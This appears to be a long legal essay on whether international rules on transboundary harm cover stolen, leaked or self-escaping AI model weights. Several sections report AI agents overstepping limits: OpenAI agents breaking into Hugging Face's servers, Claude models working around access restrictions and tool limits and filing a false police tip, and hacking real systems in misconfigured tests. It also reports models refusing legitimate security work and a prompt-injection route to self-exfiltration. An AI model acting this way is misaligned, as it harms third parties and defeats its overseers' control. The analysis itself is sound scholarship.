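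A company's security level indicates which attackers it can stop, but the yearly chance of escape also depends on how often the attackers it can't stop try. The chance would probably be well above 2% a year if a capable intelligence service made one company's weights a priority, while 2% might be too high if states mostly stayed away.

Weights have leaked before. Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023, and a version of a model from the French company Mistral appeared online in January 2024. Mistral said an employee of one of its customers had leaked it. Both leaks came from copies the developer had given to outsiders, and neither model was the most capable of its time. Thieves have also gone after other secrets. *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google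 engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI infrastructure to benefit China. These cases show that people want AI companies' secrets, but there are too few of them to estimate how often such incidents happen, and they exclude any theft that nobody noticed.

Escape by a model's own action seemed more speculative before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026), the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also got into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, which in computing usually means passwords and access keys. An agent with the right keys could reach its own weights, but it would still have to move a very large set of files unnoticed and find enough chips to run them. The incident therefore supports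 a higher estimate of the risk but does not show that such an escape is likely.

### What an escape could lead to

The closest precedent for a stolen digital tool is EternalBlue, attack code that the US National Security Agency developed and lost. Hackers published it in April 2017. Within a month, other attackers had built it into WannaCry, a program that locked computers in about 150 countries and led English hospitals to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. Harm on that scale would easily count as significant, though probably not as disastrous.

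AI models already help with attacks of this kind. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them, with the AI carrying out most of the operation. Anthropic closed the accounts it had identified, which it could not have done if the group had been running stolen weights. The group's purpose was espionage, however. A group that can cause a disaster may not want to, which is one reason to keep the second figure in the example low.

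The biological evidence is more mixed. In mid-2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks involved in making a virus. About 5% of those with access to AI models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the trial did not test how much they could help a trained biologist. *Closing the AI Security Gap* treats a novel pandemic as one possible result of stolen model weights, and in that case the figure of 10,000 deaths could be far too low.

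It will be hard to show that weight escape carries a "high probability of significant harm". The chance of harm from an escape cannot exceed the chance of the escape itself. If the chance of escape is 2% a year, the yearly chance of harm is at most 2%, even if serious cyberattacks were certain to follow. A claimant would therefore have to rely on the possibility of disaster, or argue that a moderate chance of very serious harm falls in the middle of the Commission's range.

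### What developers have already said

The best evidence of what an informed observer knows is the frameworks that most large developers publish, which set out the dangers they expect and what they will do about them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Google DeepMind's framework refers to RAND's scale and recommends security levels for models that reach particular dangerous capabilities. Given these publications, a government could hardly argue that nobody had connected the theft of model weights with disaster.

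When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, for example, it applied its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, though it had not established that the model could do so. The ASL-3 security standard was not designed to stop some attackers, including states that specifically target the company. Any government that read the company's documents on these safeguards knew about both the possible danger and the limits of the security.

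These statements should be discounted somewhat, because a company can gain from describing its product as dangerously powerful. An informed observer would compare the company's account with independent tests. But companies also have reasons to play down danger, especially when the evidence is in their own logs. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that OpenAI described the Hugging Face break-in as "unprecedented". *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that researchers found warning signs from two months earlier, and that OpenAI acknowledged it should have responded faster to some early signs of unauthorised behaviour. Even an unprecedented event can be one that a properly informed observer should have expected.

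The early signs were inside a company, and its government may not have known about them. That only partly excuses the government, because it has a continuing duty to identify risky activities.

### Whether stolen weights add much to open ones

Anyone can legally download a capable model, so a thief may gain little by stealing one. The research group Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by about three months on average. Suppose a stolen model would be useful to attackers for two years, and an equally capable open model appeared three months after the theft. If the danger stayed constant over the two years, the theft would account for only an eighth of it, or 1.25 of the 10 expected deaths in the example.

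The Hugging Face incident gives this objection some support. James (2026) reports in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* that two Anthropic models refused to analyse the attack logs, so Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which is known for publishing its models' weights. An open model was good enough for serious security work that leading American models would not do. Competitors can also copy a model's abilities without taking its weights by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that American companies and officials are increasingly worried about this. Companies may be able to block direct attempts fairly easily, but they have more trouble when a competitor buys conversations with their models from third parties.

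Still, three months could matter a lot. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that threat detection and defensive countermeasures take longer to scale up, so a thief would have the new abilities when defenders were least ready. Developers also use models internally before releasing them, and those models may be further ahead of open models than public comparisons suggest. The lag in the abilities that matter for a weapon may also differ from the average lag on general tests.

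The objection has little support in the text of the Articles. Article 1 concerns the risk that an activity involves, and nothing in it exempts an activity because a similar danger exists elsewhere. Brunnée, writing about climate change, quotes the European Court of Human Rights as saying that no state should escape responsibility by pointing to that of others. It would be odd if the United States could neglect the security of its companies' weights because Chinese companies publish theirs. But a tribunal assessing the size of the risk would have to compare it with something, and the most sensible comparison is with what attackers could do anyway. The objection is therefore fairly strong for an ageing model with an open equivalent and much weaker for an unreleased model well ahead of open ones.

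### Precaution and uncertain risks

Much of this evidence is incomplete, but Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law does not allow governments to wait for more. They address the risk that an AI system beyond human control could cause human extinction. In one of their scenarios, a form of weight escape, a highly intelligent system spreads copies of itself across the internet and nobody can switch it off.

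Druzin and colleagues treat the danger as credible even though experts disagree about it. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They accept that there is no agreed probability and claim only that it is above zero. That claim is easy to accept but establishes little, since almost any catastrophe has a probability above zero.

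They then invoke the precautionary principle. Its best-known form, Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Extinction is irreversible, so if the principle applies to AI at all, it applies to the threat of extinction.

The most doubtful step is applying the precautionary principle to AI. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration refers to measures against "environmental degradation". Druzin and colleagues argue that precaution has become a general principle of international law, because states have included it in treaties on chemicals and biotechnology and in trade rules on food safety, and because the environmental declarations were largely about protecting people. Their footnotes also cite serious disagreement. The World Trade Organization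 (WTO) Appellate Body said in 1998 that the principle had yet to be authoritatively formulated, at least outside environmental law. A WTO panel found in 2006 that lawyers were still debating its status, and the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that in general international law it applied only to the environment.

The International Court of Justice did not resolve this in its 2025 climate opinion, saying only that precaution guides the standard of care "where applicable". *The ICJ's Caution Regarding Precaution* (Shrivastava, 2025) concludes that the Court did not affirm precaution as a self-contained principle, probably because states disagreed so widely about its status. Two judges criticised the Court for calling precaution an "approach or principle" without choosing between the two.

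Druzin and colleagues also need the precautionary principle to require states to act, not just permit them to. They attribute a weaker reading to the international lawyer James Crawford, under which the principle only justifies regulation a government has chosen to adopt, for example when another state challenges the rules as a barrier to trade. For the stronger reading, they rely mainly on the 2011 seabed mining opinion, in which the judges held that a state fails in due diligence if it disregards plausible indications of potential risk. This is the best part of their case because due diligence is already part of the no-harm rule. A claimant could therefore use the point without proving that precaution is an independent principle, but would still have to show that the no-harm rule covers AI.

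They go further and suggest that developers should have to prove a model safe before selling it. They concede that reversing the burden of proof generally lacks sufficient international support, and the International Court of Justice declined to reverse it in the 2010 Pulp Mills case.

Critics of AI regulation object to the whole approach because of its cost. John McGinnis, an American law professor, argues that the benefits of AI are certain and the existential danger is speculative, so regulators should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues respond by citing Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle who still accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Sunstein also wants governments to choose the cheapest effective measures. For weight escape, that would favour better security over a halt to development,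 so McGinnis's objection is less serious here than against broad limits on AI.

The last step relies on the right to life. Human rights treaties require a state to protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats, including those from private companies, and Druzin and colleagues argue that this duty now includes precaution. The threat need not be imminent. In a 2022 decision on a complaint against Australia, the UN Human Rights Committee considered dangers from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. A human rights claim also has a practical advantage: human rights bodies already hear individual complaints, whereas it may be hard to find a court with jurisdiction over a dispute between states about AI. But the Committee endorsed precaution in connection with the environment and climate change, and the European Court of Human Rights has required a "real and immediate" risk in cases about police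 protection. Extending this duty of precaution to AI is a reasonable proposal, but no decision that Druzin and colleagues cite does so.

The Commission's commentary supports a more limited version of their argument. It states that a government does not generally bear the risk of unforeseeable consequences, but also that prevention may call for "abundant caution" where full scientific certainty is lacking and the damage could be serious or irreversible. These statements are compatible because an uncertain event can still be foreseeable. Nobody knows how likely thieves are to steal a frontier model and use it to attack a power grid, but developers, governments and security researchers have all described the possibility, so the state of origin could not call such an attack unforeseeable. It might have a better defence if the harm came from an ability that no test had revealed and no researcher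 had suggested.

Precaution is less useful for bringing an activity within the Articles. The duty of prevention in Article 3 applies only to activities that already involve a risk as Article 2(a) defines it, and the Commission discussed precaution in connection with the care that states owe for those activities. Shrivastava similarly applies precaution while the science is uncertain and prevention once someone can objectively establish a risk of significant harm. The evidence on weight security and misuse is probably enough to establish that risk for the most capable models, but the risk of extinction is harder to fit within the Articles.

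In its 1997 judgment on a dam project on the Danube, the International Court of Justice told Hungary and Slovakia to "look afresh" at the environmental effects of a power plant. But it did not let Hungary use a danger the Court considered too vague as grounds for ending the treaty. A government that complained of a risk of extinction without explaining how the other state's companies might cause it would risk having its claim rejected for the same reason.

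## Whether the harm comes from the activity's physical consequences

The 2001 Articles cover frontier AI development only if the harm it risks would come from the activity's physical consequences, so a real danger of mass deaths abroad is not enough by itself. This requirement is the biggest obstacle to applying the Articles to escaped model weights.

### What the test requires

The International Law Commission explained the physical consequences test in paragraphs 16 and 17 of its commentary on Article 1. According to paragraph 16, the Commission wanted to keep the project manageable and leave out states' economic policies, and thought the most effective way to do this was to cover only activities whose physical consequences cross a border and cause significant harm.

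Under paragraph 17, the consequence must arise, or be capable of arising, out of the very nature of the activity. The Commission inferred from this that the activity must itself have a physical quality and that the consequences must flow from that quality. A reservoir meets both requirements because it holds a great mass of water, which can drown people downstream if the dam bursts. A banknote printing works meets the first, since it is a factory full of heavy machinery. But if it prints so much money that prices soar in a neighbouring country that uses the same currency, it fails the second, because the harm comes from the amount of money printed and not from the machinery.

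In 1978, before the phrase "physical consequences" was in use, a working group of the Commission considered whether to confine the topic to the use and management of the physical environment. In 1983 Robert Quentin-Baxter, the first special rapporteur, wrote that it would include "all physical uses of territory giving rise to adverse physical transboundary effects". Dias and Coco, in *Cyber due diligence in international law*, a University of Oxford study, quote this to show that he never meant to limit the topic to ecology. They are right, but his formula also requires both the use of territory and its effects abroad to be physical. He did not extend the topic beyond physical activities and effects because he thought state practice in other areas was too undeveloped. Governments did not agree, for example, on what distinguished fair from unfair competition.

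Only five governments had commented on the Commission's draft articles by April 2000, when the UN Secretary-General published their comments in *International liability for injurious consequences arising out of acts not prohibited* (2000). The Netherlands accepted that the articles needed a manageable scope but doubted that "physical" was broad enough. The United Kingdom complained that nobody could be sure which activities Article 1 covered and predicted avoidable disputes. It suggested a list, a duty on each state to designate its own risky activities, or regional agreements with more detailed lists. Neither government mentioned computers in its comments on Article 1. The Commission knew of the Netherlands' doubt but kept the word "physical", and it adopted no list.

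### Why physical harm is not enough

The test concerns how the activity causes harm, not whether the harm itself is physical. Suppose a country that grows most of a region's grain bans exports to keep bread cheap at home, and people in a neighbouring country starve. Their deaths are physical harm, but they result from a trade policy, which is the kind of cause the Commission meant to exclude.

The test can also be met when the final loss is partly financial. If an oil spill drifts across a border and closes a fishery for a year, the boats are undamaged, and what the fishermen lose is mostly income. That loss still comes from a physical consequence, the oil in the water. (Whether a tribunal would compensate it is another matter, as the American shopkeepers in Trail Smelter found.)

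The test therefore depends on how the activity causes the harm. Physical harm to the victim helps a claimant show harm to persons or property, as Article 2(b) requires, but it does not show that the activity caused the harm through its physical consequences, which Article 1 also requires. Much of the intuitive case for treating frontier AI as hazardous depends on how severe the final harm could be, but severity is irrelevant to the physical consequences test.

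### Five cases

Training and serving models uses a lot of electricity, and some data centres burn gas on site or keep diesel generators for power cuts. If their exhaust crossed a border and made people ill, the harm would be a physical consequence of burning fuel, and the case would resemble Trail Smelter.

*Extraterritorial Environmental Accountability of AI Data Centers* applies the law on transboundary harm to effects of this kind, using 247 AI data centre projects announced between 2018 and 2025. It estimates their cross-border impact in the first year at 21.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 1.78 billion litres of water, and concludes that these amounts meet a threshold of "appreciable harm" in customary law. It is doubtful that they meet the threshold in the 2001 Articles, which require a risk of "significant" harm. The carbon total is less than 0.1% of the world's yearly emissions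 and comes from many companies in many countries. The United Kingdom assumed in 2000 that the Articles would not cover groups of activities that are each nearly harmless. Water use in one country harms another only if the two share the source. Data centre pollution therefore meets the physical consequences test, but the harm may be too small for the Articles to apply.

A claimant might argue that if a data centre's exhaust brings it under the Articles, the state must also prevent harm from the model weights. Article 3 requires the state of origin to prevent significant transboundary harm, and Article 2(c) defines transboundary harm by where it occurs, without mentioning physical consequences. The United Kingdom pointed out that the draft definition required no causal relationship between the activity and the harm, and the final definition doesn't require one either. Read literally, the Articles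 would make a state that hosts a data centre polluting enough to be covered prevent every kind of significant transboundary harm from it, including harm from stolen weights. That reading cannot be right, because it would also make a state prevent transboundary harm from its central bank's monetary policy if the bank had a large enough diesel generator.

Suppose an attacker runs a stolen model, which breaks into a foreign grid operator's control system and cuts the power to a city in winter. Patients on ventilators die and transformers burn out. The developer's activity involves physical things, such as chips, drives and buildings, but the harm does not come from them. One test is whether the danger would change if the physical object did. The model's weights would do the same damage from a different drive, building or kind of chip. Gunpowder is different, because the danger comes from the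 powder itself.

**Weights that help make a pathogen.** An epidemic could be the worst of the five harms, but the developer's activity is further removed from it. The model supplies instructions and helps correct mistakes, but someone still has to obtain materials, grow the pathogen and release it. That laboratory work is physical and the epidemic results from it, so the Articles might well apply to the laboratory and the state where it is located. The developer contributed advice, as a textbook or tutor might, though the advice could be far more useful.

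Criminals could use a copy of a model to commit mass fraud, running thousands of convincing scams at once. A tribunal could treat the victims' lost money as harm to property, but nothing physical connects the developer's activity to the loss. Fraud also resembles the economic harm that the International Law Commission wanted to exclude, although the Commission was concerned with harm caused by state policies.

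A model that floods a country with false stories during an election affects what people believe. If the losers rioted, people might die, but their deaths would come from persuasion and anger. Without violence, it would be hard to identify any harm to persons, property or the environment, or to measure the effect by the factual and objective standards the International Law Commission expected.

| Case | Is the final harm physical? | Does the activity have a physical quality? | Does the harm flow from that quality? | Result |
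|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution from a data centre | Yes | Yes, it burns fuel and uses water | Yes | Passes, if the harm is significant |
| Escaped weights disable a power grid | Yes | Only in the hardware | No, it comes from running the software | Probably fails |
| Weights help make a pathogen | Yes | Only in the hardware | No, it comes from someone else's laboratory work | Probably fails |
| Mass fraud | No | Only in the hardware | No | Fails |
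| Election interference | Usually not | Only in the hardware | No | Fails |

The result may differ for a product that contains AI. If a company tests a delivery drone near a border and faulty software steers it into a crowd on the other side, the activity is flying a heavy object at speed, and the injuries come from the drone's weight and motion. The software caused the accident, but the Articles could apply as they would if a bolt had failed.

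### A leaked virus and a published sequence

Biology is a closer comparison than smelting, because a biological danger can exist both as a physical thing and as information. In 2007 the virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a research and vaccine site at Pirbright in southern England, probably through leaking drains, and infected cattle on nearby farms. If a border had run between the site and the farms, the physical consequences test would have been easy to meet, because the site handled living virus and the disease spread by infecting animals, without anyone deciding that it should. The International Law Commission's *International liability for injurious consequences arising out of acts not prohibited* (1996), a working group's draft of the articles, lists the manipulation of micro-organisms among the reasons for having rules.

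Publishing a virus's genetic sequence is different because the sequence itself cannot infect anyone. Scientists published the sequence of poliovirus in 1981, and for about twenty years nobody could turn it back into a virus. In 2002 researchers at Stony Brook, in New York, ordered short pieces of DNA from a commercial supplier, joined them and produced poliovirus that paralysed mice. They needed the sequence to do this, but it was equally dangerous on paper, on a disk or in someone's memory. If a terrorist had used the same method to start an epidemic, its physical source would have been the terrorist's laboratory, not the journal that printed the sequence.

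Model weights are like the sequence in the way that matters most under Article 1. A file of weights does nothing until someone loads it onto suitable chips and runs it, and its danger does not depend on what it is stored on. Weights are much closer to a finished product, though. Skilled people needed months of laboratory work to make poliovirus from its sequence, whereas a thief with the right servers could have a stolen model working within hours. This makes stealing weights more dangerous than publishing most sequences, but it does not make the weights physical.

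A claimant's best case under Article 1 is a model that escapes by its own action, since there is no thief to blame. If the model copied itself across the internet and shut down a power grid, it would behave much like an infection, and the harm would arise from the nature of what had escaped. Computer worms already spread this way. In 2017, WannaCry copied itself from machine to machine without anyone choosing most of its victims. But a worm spreads because computers carry out its instructions, and to rule for the claimant, a tribunal would have to decide that carrying out instructions is a physical process in the relevant sense. It could decide this for an attack on a grid, where the instructions move physical switches, but it would be going well beyond any example in the commentary.

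### The arguments for including weights

The physical consequences test would exclude nothing if it covered everything that uses electricity. The most literal argument for applying it to AI is that model weights are already physical, since they are stored as electric charges on drives in a particular building and leave it as signals through a cable. On this view, storing them is a physical activity and their escape is a physical consequence. But a central bank's decision to raise interest rates also travels through cables and changes records on drives, and the test was meant to exclude such policies.

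A claimant could also point out that the International Law Commission was willing to accept long causal chains. Its general commentary noted that people were getting better at tracing harm back to its source, even through several intermediate links. Damage from stolen model weights would need such a chain. But the Commission described the chain as "the physical link between the cause (activity) and the effect (harm)". When a pesticide passes from a field into a river, then into fish and the people who eat them, every stage is physical. The passage therefore helps a claimant argue that a long or complex chain can qualify, but not that a chain that runs through information can.

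The argument from the test's purpose is more serious. The Commission adopted the test to keep out economic policy, but a private company that trains a model is not making policy, and guarding its files better would not require changes to trade or currency law. A claimant could therefore argue that the exclusion should not apply. The Commission also wrote that it could not forecast every future form of transboundary harm.

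International courts sometimes read old treaty terms to cover new activities. In 2009 the International Court of Justice interpreted an 1858 treaty that gave Costa Rica a right to navigate a river for purposes of "comercio", or commerce. Nicaragua argued that the word had meant only trade in goods. The Court held that it also covered carrying tourists, because the parties had used a general term and must have expected its meaning to develop.

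"Physical" is a poor candidate for the same treatment. Unlike "comercio," which described what the treaty allowed, it marks a boundary. Commerce had grown, but the ordinary meaning of "physical" has not grown to include information. The Commission could have excluded economic policy by name, but it chose a broader exclusion because it thought this would work best, and it kept the word after the Netherlands questioned it. An interpreter can use purpose to decide a close case, such as the self-copying model, but not to disregard a word in the text.

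### The arguments against

The usual objection to including weights is that information does harm only when somebody uses it. That is broadly true, though the self-copying model is a partial exception. But a tribunal should separate two difficulties within this objection. Another person's choice comes between the developer and the harm, and the weights have no physical quality that could cause the harm. Even if a tribunal decided that a foreseeable theft does not excuse the state of origin, the claim would still fail for lack of a physical quality. The Commission accepted that a weapons stockpile could qualify because explosives can go off by accident, but stored weights cannot hurt anyone by accident in that way.

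The text strongly supports the objection. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and uses the drafting history mainly to confirm that meaning or resolve an ambiguity. The 2001 Articles are not a treaty, but a tribunal would probably interpret them similarly. The ordinary meaning of "through their physical consequences" suggests smoke, water, blast or disease. The state practice that the Commission's working group collected in 1996 concerned similar hazards, including French target practice near the Swiss border, an oil spill in Washington State that fouled beaches in British Columbia, and Czechoslovak nuclear reactors close to Austria.

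The drafting history does not clearly support either side. In 1996, the International Law Commission working group's draft of what became paragraph 17 of the commentary on Article 1 required the consequence to arise from the nature of the activity "in response to a natural law". It also required the consequence to flow from the activity's physical quality, "not from an intervening policy decision". The Commission left both phrases out of the final commentary and did not explain why there.

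A claimant would argue that the Commission widened the test by removing these phrases. A defending government would reply that the phrases only spelled out what the remaining words already mean. The government has the better argument on natural law, because it is hard to see how a physical quality could have consequences except through the laws of nature. The phrase about policy decisions is more useful to the claimant. It suggests that the working group was worried about government decisions, as in paragraph 16, and a thief who steals weights is not making policy. But neither side should rely much on the 1996 wording, because the Commission had no time to debate that draft in detail and sent it to governments without committing itself to any particular formulation.

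These points make it unlikely that the 2001 Articles cover the escape of model weights. The conclusion is firm for fraud and election interference but less so for an attack on physical infrastructure, particularly one that a model carried out without human direction. A tribunal that wanted to include such an attack could rely on the test's purpose and on the physical damage that followed directly. That would still be a creative reading, and a government could reasonably say it had no warning of it.

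### How scholars of cyber operations read the same words

Lawyers who write about hacking faced the question of whether harm must be physical before anyone applied it to AI. Most cyber operations copy, lock or delete data without damaging the machines that hold it. If international law required physical harm, a state's duty to stop hackers on its territory from harming other countries would cover very little of what hackers do.

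Dias and Coco argue that the no-harm rule covers non-physical harm, including large financial losses, corrupted data and political damage, but they do not claim that the 2001 Articles do. They say the Commission limited the Articles to physical harm for practical reasons, which left the customary rule free to develop. That is a fair reading of paragraph 16. So two of the scholars most willing to apply transboundary harm law to computers rely on the customary rule, rather than the Articles, to cover non-physical harm.

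Some of their evidence is weaker than it appears. They cite the Commission's surveys of state practice for claims over non-material injury, such as anxiety about possible nuclear damage and the cost of relocating a population. But these non-physical losses have a physical source, radiation. The claims show that the final harm need not be physical, which the wording of Article 1 already allows, but not that the activity can lack a physical quality.

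Dias and Coco also rely on a series of telecommunications treaties, starting in 1927, under which states must not let their radio stations interfere with those of other countries. These are useful precedents for treating lost function as harm, because interference can make a radio service useless without breaking any equipment. But interference is still physical, because radio waves cross the border and drown out other signals whatever the broadcaster is saying.

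The 1936 convention on the use of broadcasting in the cause of peace, which Dias and Coco also cite, is a better precedent for harm through information. It prohibits broadcasts designed to incite people in another country to act against that country's internal order or security. The danger lies in the content, and harm occurs only if listeners act on it, much as stolen weights cause harm only if someone uses them. But states dealt with that danger by writing a treaty about it. The convention shows that governments can accept duties over harmful information, but it is weak evidence that a general text about physical consequences already contains such duties.

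Kreuzer (2024), in *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace*, similarly argues that the customary rule probably extends beyond physical harm, though he accepts that the Commission limited the Articles to physical harm to make them manageable. He writes that states found this limit too restrictive during the drafting, but the comment he cites is from the Netherlands, which only expressed a doubt. He also points out that excluding non-physical harm would drastically reduce the rule's relevance to cyberspace. That is a good reason for states to want a broader rule, but it does not prove that they have accepted one, and Kreuzer himself would like to see more evidence of their legal views.

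When discussing the type of harm, both works treat the limit in the Articles as a limit on the harm that victims suffer, and do not discuss paragraph 17's requirement that the activity itself have a physical quality. This makes little difference for most hacking, since the harm is usually non-physical and the Articles would exclude it on either reading. It matters a great deal for AI, because the most feared disasters from escaped weights are physical. On the two works' reading, a stolen model that helped to cause an epidemic or a fatal blackout might fall within the Articles, but paragraph 17 makes that unlikely. Pemmaraju's suggestion that some of the duties might extend to cyberattacks faces the same difficulty, though it deserves some weight because he was in charge of the final draft.

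### Lost function and data in the law of armed conflict

Governments have debated physical harm from computers in much more detail under international humanitarian law, which limits how armies may fight. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines an "attack" as an act of violence against the adversary. A commander planning an attack must take precautions to spare civilians, and must call it off if the expected harm to them would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Fewer rules apply to an operation that does not amount to an attack.

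Lawyers have usually measured violence by its results: death, injury, damage or destruction. *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, compares how states apply this measure to cyber operations. By the end of 2025, 36 states had published positions on international law in cyberspace, and 24 of them mentioned the notion of attack. Six states take a restrictive view, under which a cyber operation is an attack only if its effects resemble those of ordinary weapons. Twelve take a broader view, under which disabling a system can count as an attack. The other six have not committed to either view.

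Israel takes the restrictive view. It treats an operation that causes a loss of function as an attack only if physical damage causes that loss or is expected to follow from it, as when cutting the power to a military airfield is likely to make an aircraft crash. France, by contrast, treats an operation as an attack if the target stops providing its service, even temporarily and reversibly.

States also disagree about whether data is an "object", a status that would protect civilian data from direct attack. Only 11 have taken up the question. Seven think data can be an object, two say it cannot because objects are visible and tangible, and two want further study. The International Committee of the Red Cross has warned that leaving out essential civilian data, such as medical and tax records, would create a serious gap in protection.

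These positions could help a claimant show harm under the 2001 Articles. If a stolen model locked a hospital's records without damaging any machines, the state of origin might deny that this was harm to property. The claimant could answer that twice as many states take the broader view of a cyber attack as take the restrictive one. The comparison is not exact, since the two bodies of law have different purposes and most states have not published a view. But it would be odd for a government that considers disabling a hospital network an attack in wartime to deny that it is harm in peacetime.

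The comparison is much less helpful on the link between the activity and the harm. In one of Biggio and Kastelic's scenarios, soldiers plan to use malicious software against a power grid's control system, and they expect the resulting failures to start fires that damage or destroy two data centres. This counts as an attack under both the restrictive and the broader view, even though the weapon is code, because the law of armed conflict classifies an operation by its expected effects. Article 1 of the 2001 Articles also requires the activity itself to have a physical quality. Developing a model that makes such an operation possible can therefore fall outside the Articles even when the operation meets the strictest definition of an attack in war.

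## Whether theft or misuse by others breaks the link

Escaped model weights usually do harm only after someone takes them and that person or another decides to misuse them. In a related example in its commentary on the 2001 Articles, the International Law Commission wrote that storing weapons does not mean that anyone will use them in war. But a stockpile may still come within the Articles, because explosives can go off by accident and storing them therefore carries "an inherent risk of disastrous misadventure".

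The same shells could kill as many people in an accident as in a war, but in a war they kill because somebody decides to fire them, not just because of the chemicals inside them. The Commission excluded their use in war even though it is entirely foreseeable, since an army stores shells so that it can fire them. Foreseeability therefore does not explain why the Commission treated accidents and war differently, and proof that everyone expected criminals to misuse a stolen model would not be enough to bring the model within Article 1.

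Stolen weights used against a hospital look more like shells fired in war than like an explosion at the depot. But there is a decent argument for reading the Commission's example narrowly. The Commission mentioned war but not theft, and may have been thinking of the army that owns the shells, whose decision to fight falls under the separate law on the use of force. Nuclear treaties make a similar distinction. Under the 1963 Vienna Convention on nuclear liability, a plant's operator can be liable for damage from stolen nuclear material for up to twenty years after the theft, but not for damage directly caused by armed conflict.

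So the example probably does not exclude every theft, and a tribunal could reasonably find that a badly guarded explosives depot carries an inherent risk of burglary. That reasoning would be less useful for AI, because model weights have no dangerous physical property even before they are stolen, unlike plutonium, which remains radioactive after a theft. The lack of such a property is also why it is so hard to show that weights meet the physical consequences test.

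### Theft, leaks and models that act alone

An escape of model weights is less like an accidental explosion at the depot when more people have to make a harmful choice before the damage occurs. The least similar case is one in which a gang breaks into a developer's network, copies the weights and sells them to a second gang, which uses them to shut down a foreign port. Both gangs have decided to commit serious crimes, and the second may never have had any contact with the developer.

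An accidental leak removes one of those choices, because nobody has to steal the weights. An engineer might set the permissions on a storage folder wrongly and leave the weights on the open internet for a weekend. That is an accident in the ordinary sense, but unlike a depot explosion, it hurts no one until somebody misuses a copy. A leak strengthens the case that the government supervised the company badly, because a routine check might have caught the mistake. It may also give far more people access to the weights than a theft would, since a thief usually has reasons to keep them private.

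A model that copies itself to an outside machine and damages foreign systems, without anyone telling it to, comes closest to the Commission's inherent misadventure. Nobody has stolen the model or decided to attack anyone. The danger comes from the model itself, which training has made good at completing tasks with whatever tools it can reach. The harm would be as unwelcome to the developer as an explosion is to the owner of a depot. But if an outsider hid instructions in a web page that tricked the model into sending out its own weights, the outsider would have used the model to commit a theft.

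Companies have already reported models that took harmful or unwanted actions on outside systems while their weights stayed where they were. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data behind an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies.

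The best-known of these incidents took place on 18 July. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in the form there, saying it might have information about a case. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them in October. They then found the tip in the site's records, labelled as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its report "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping.

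No model weights escaped in any of these cases, and the harm fell far short of what the Commission means by "significant." Anthropic could also still act on the problem. It changed its training, and Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that it also cut live web access in all its internal tests. Anthropic could not have made either change to a copy running on someone else's machines.

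Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the four it had assessed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In those, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions said that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the tests and the connection was live. The four incidents look much like industrial accidents. People told the models to hack, but nobody meant them to hack a real target, and the damage came from a set-up mistake combined with the models' capabilities.

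One of the four incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed it. A later search of about 481 million found no further case as serious. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that observers called OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July the first real-world loss of control over an AI, but Anthropic's then-unnoticed incident came earlier. After 2026, a government could hardly argue that unprompted attacks by AI models were unforeseeable. It might more plausibly argue that it had no way of knowing about a particular attack if the company itself took seven months to discover it.

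### Cause, foresight and inherent risk

Conduct is a factual cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. It is also a legal cause if the connection is direct, foreseeable and important enough to justify holding someone responsible. Marques, a law and cybersecurity researcher at Leeds Beckett University, uses this distinction in an article on states that use AI in their own cyber operations. Inherent risk, as the Commission used it in its stockpile example, is narrower than both factual and legal causation because the harm must also arise from the nature of the activity.

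Factual causation is hard to prove when the complaint is that a government did too little, because a tribunal has to compare what happened with what would have happened under reasonable supervision. If criminals got in with a stolen password because the company did not require a second form of identification, a basic security rule would probably have kept them out. If a foreign intelligence service spent two years and a large budget on the operation, it might have succeeded whatever the government had required. Causation is easiest to prove for a careless leak, which would have taken almost no money or effort to prevent.

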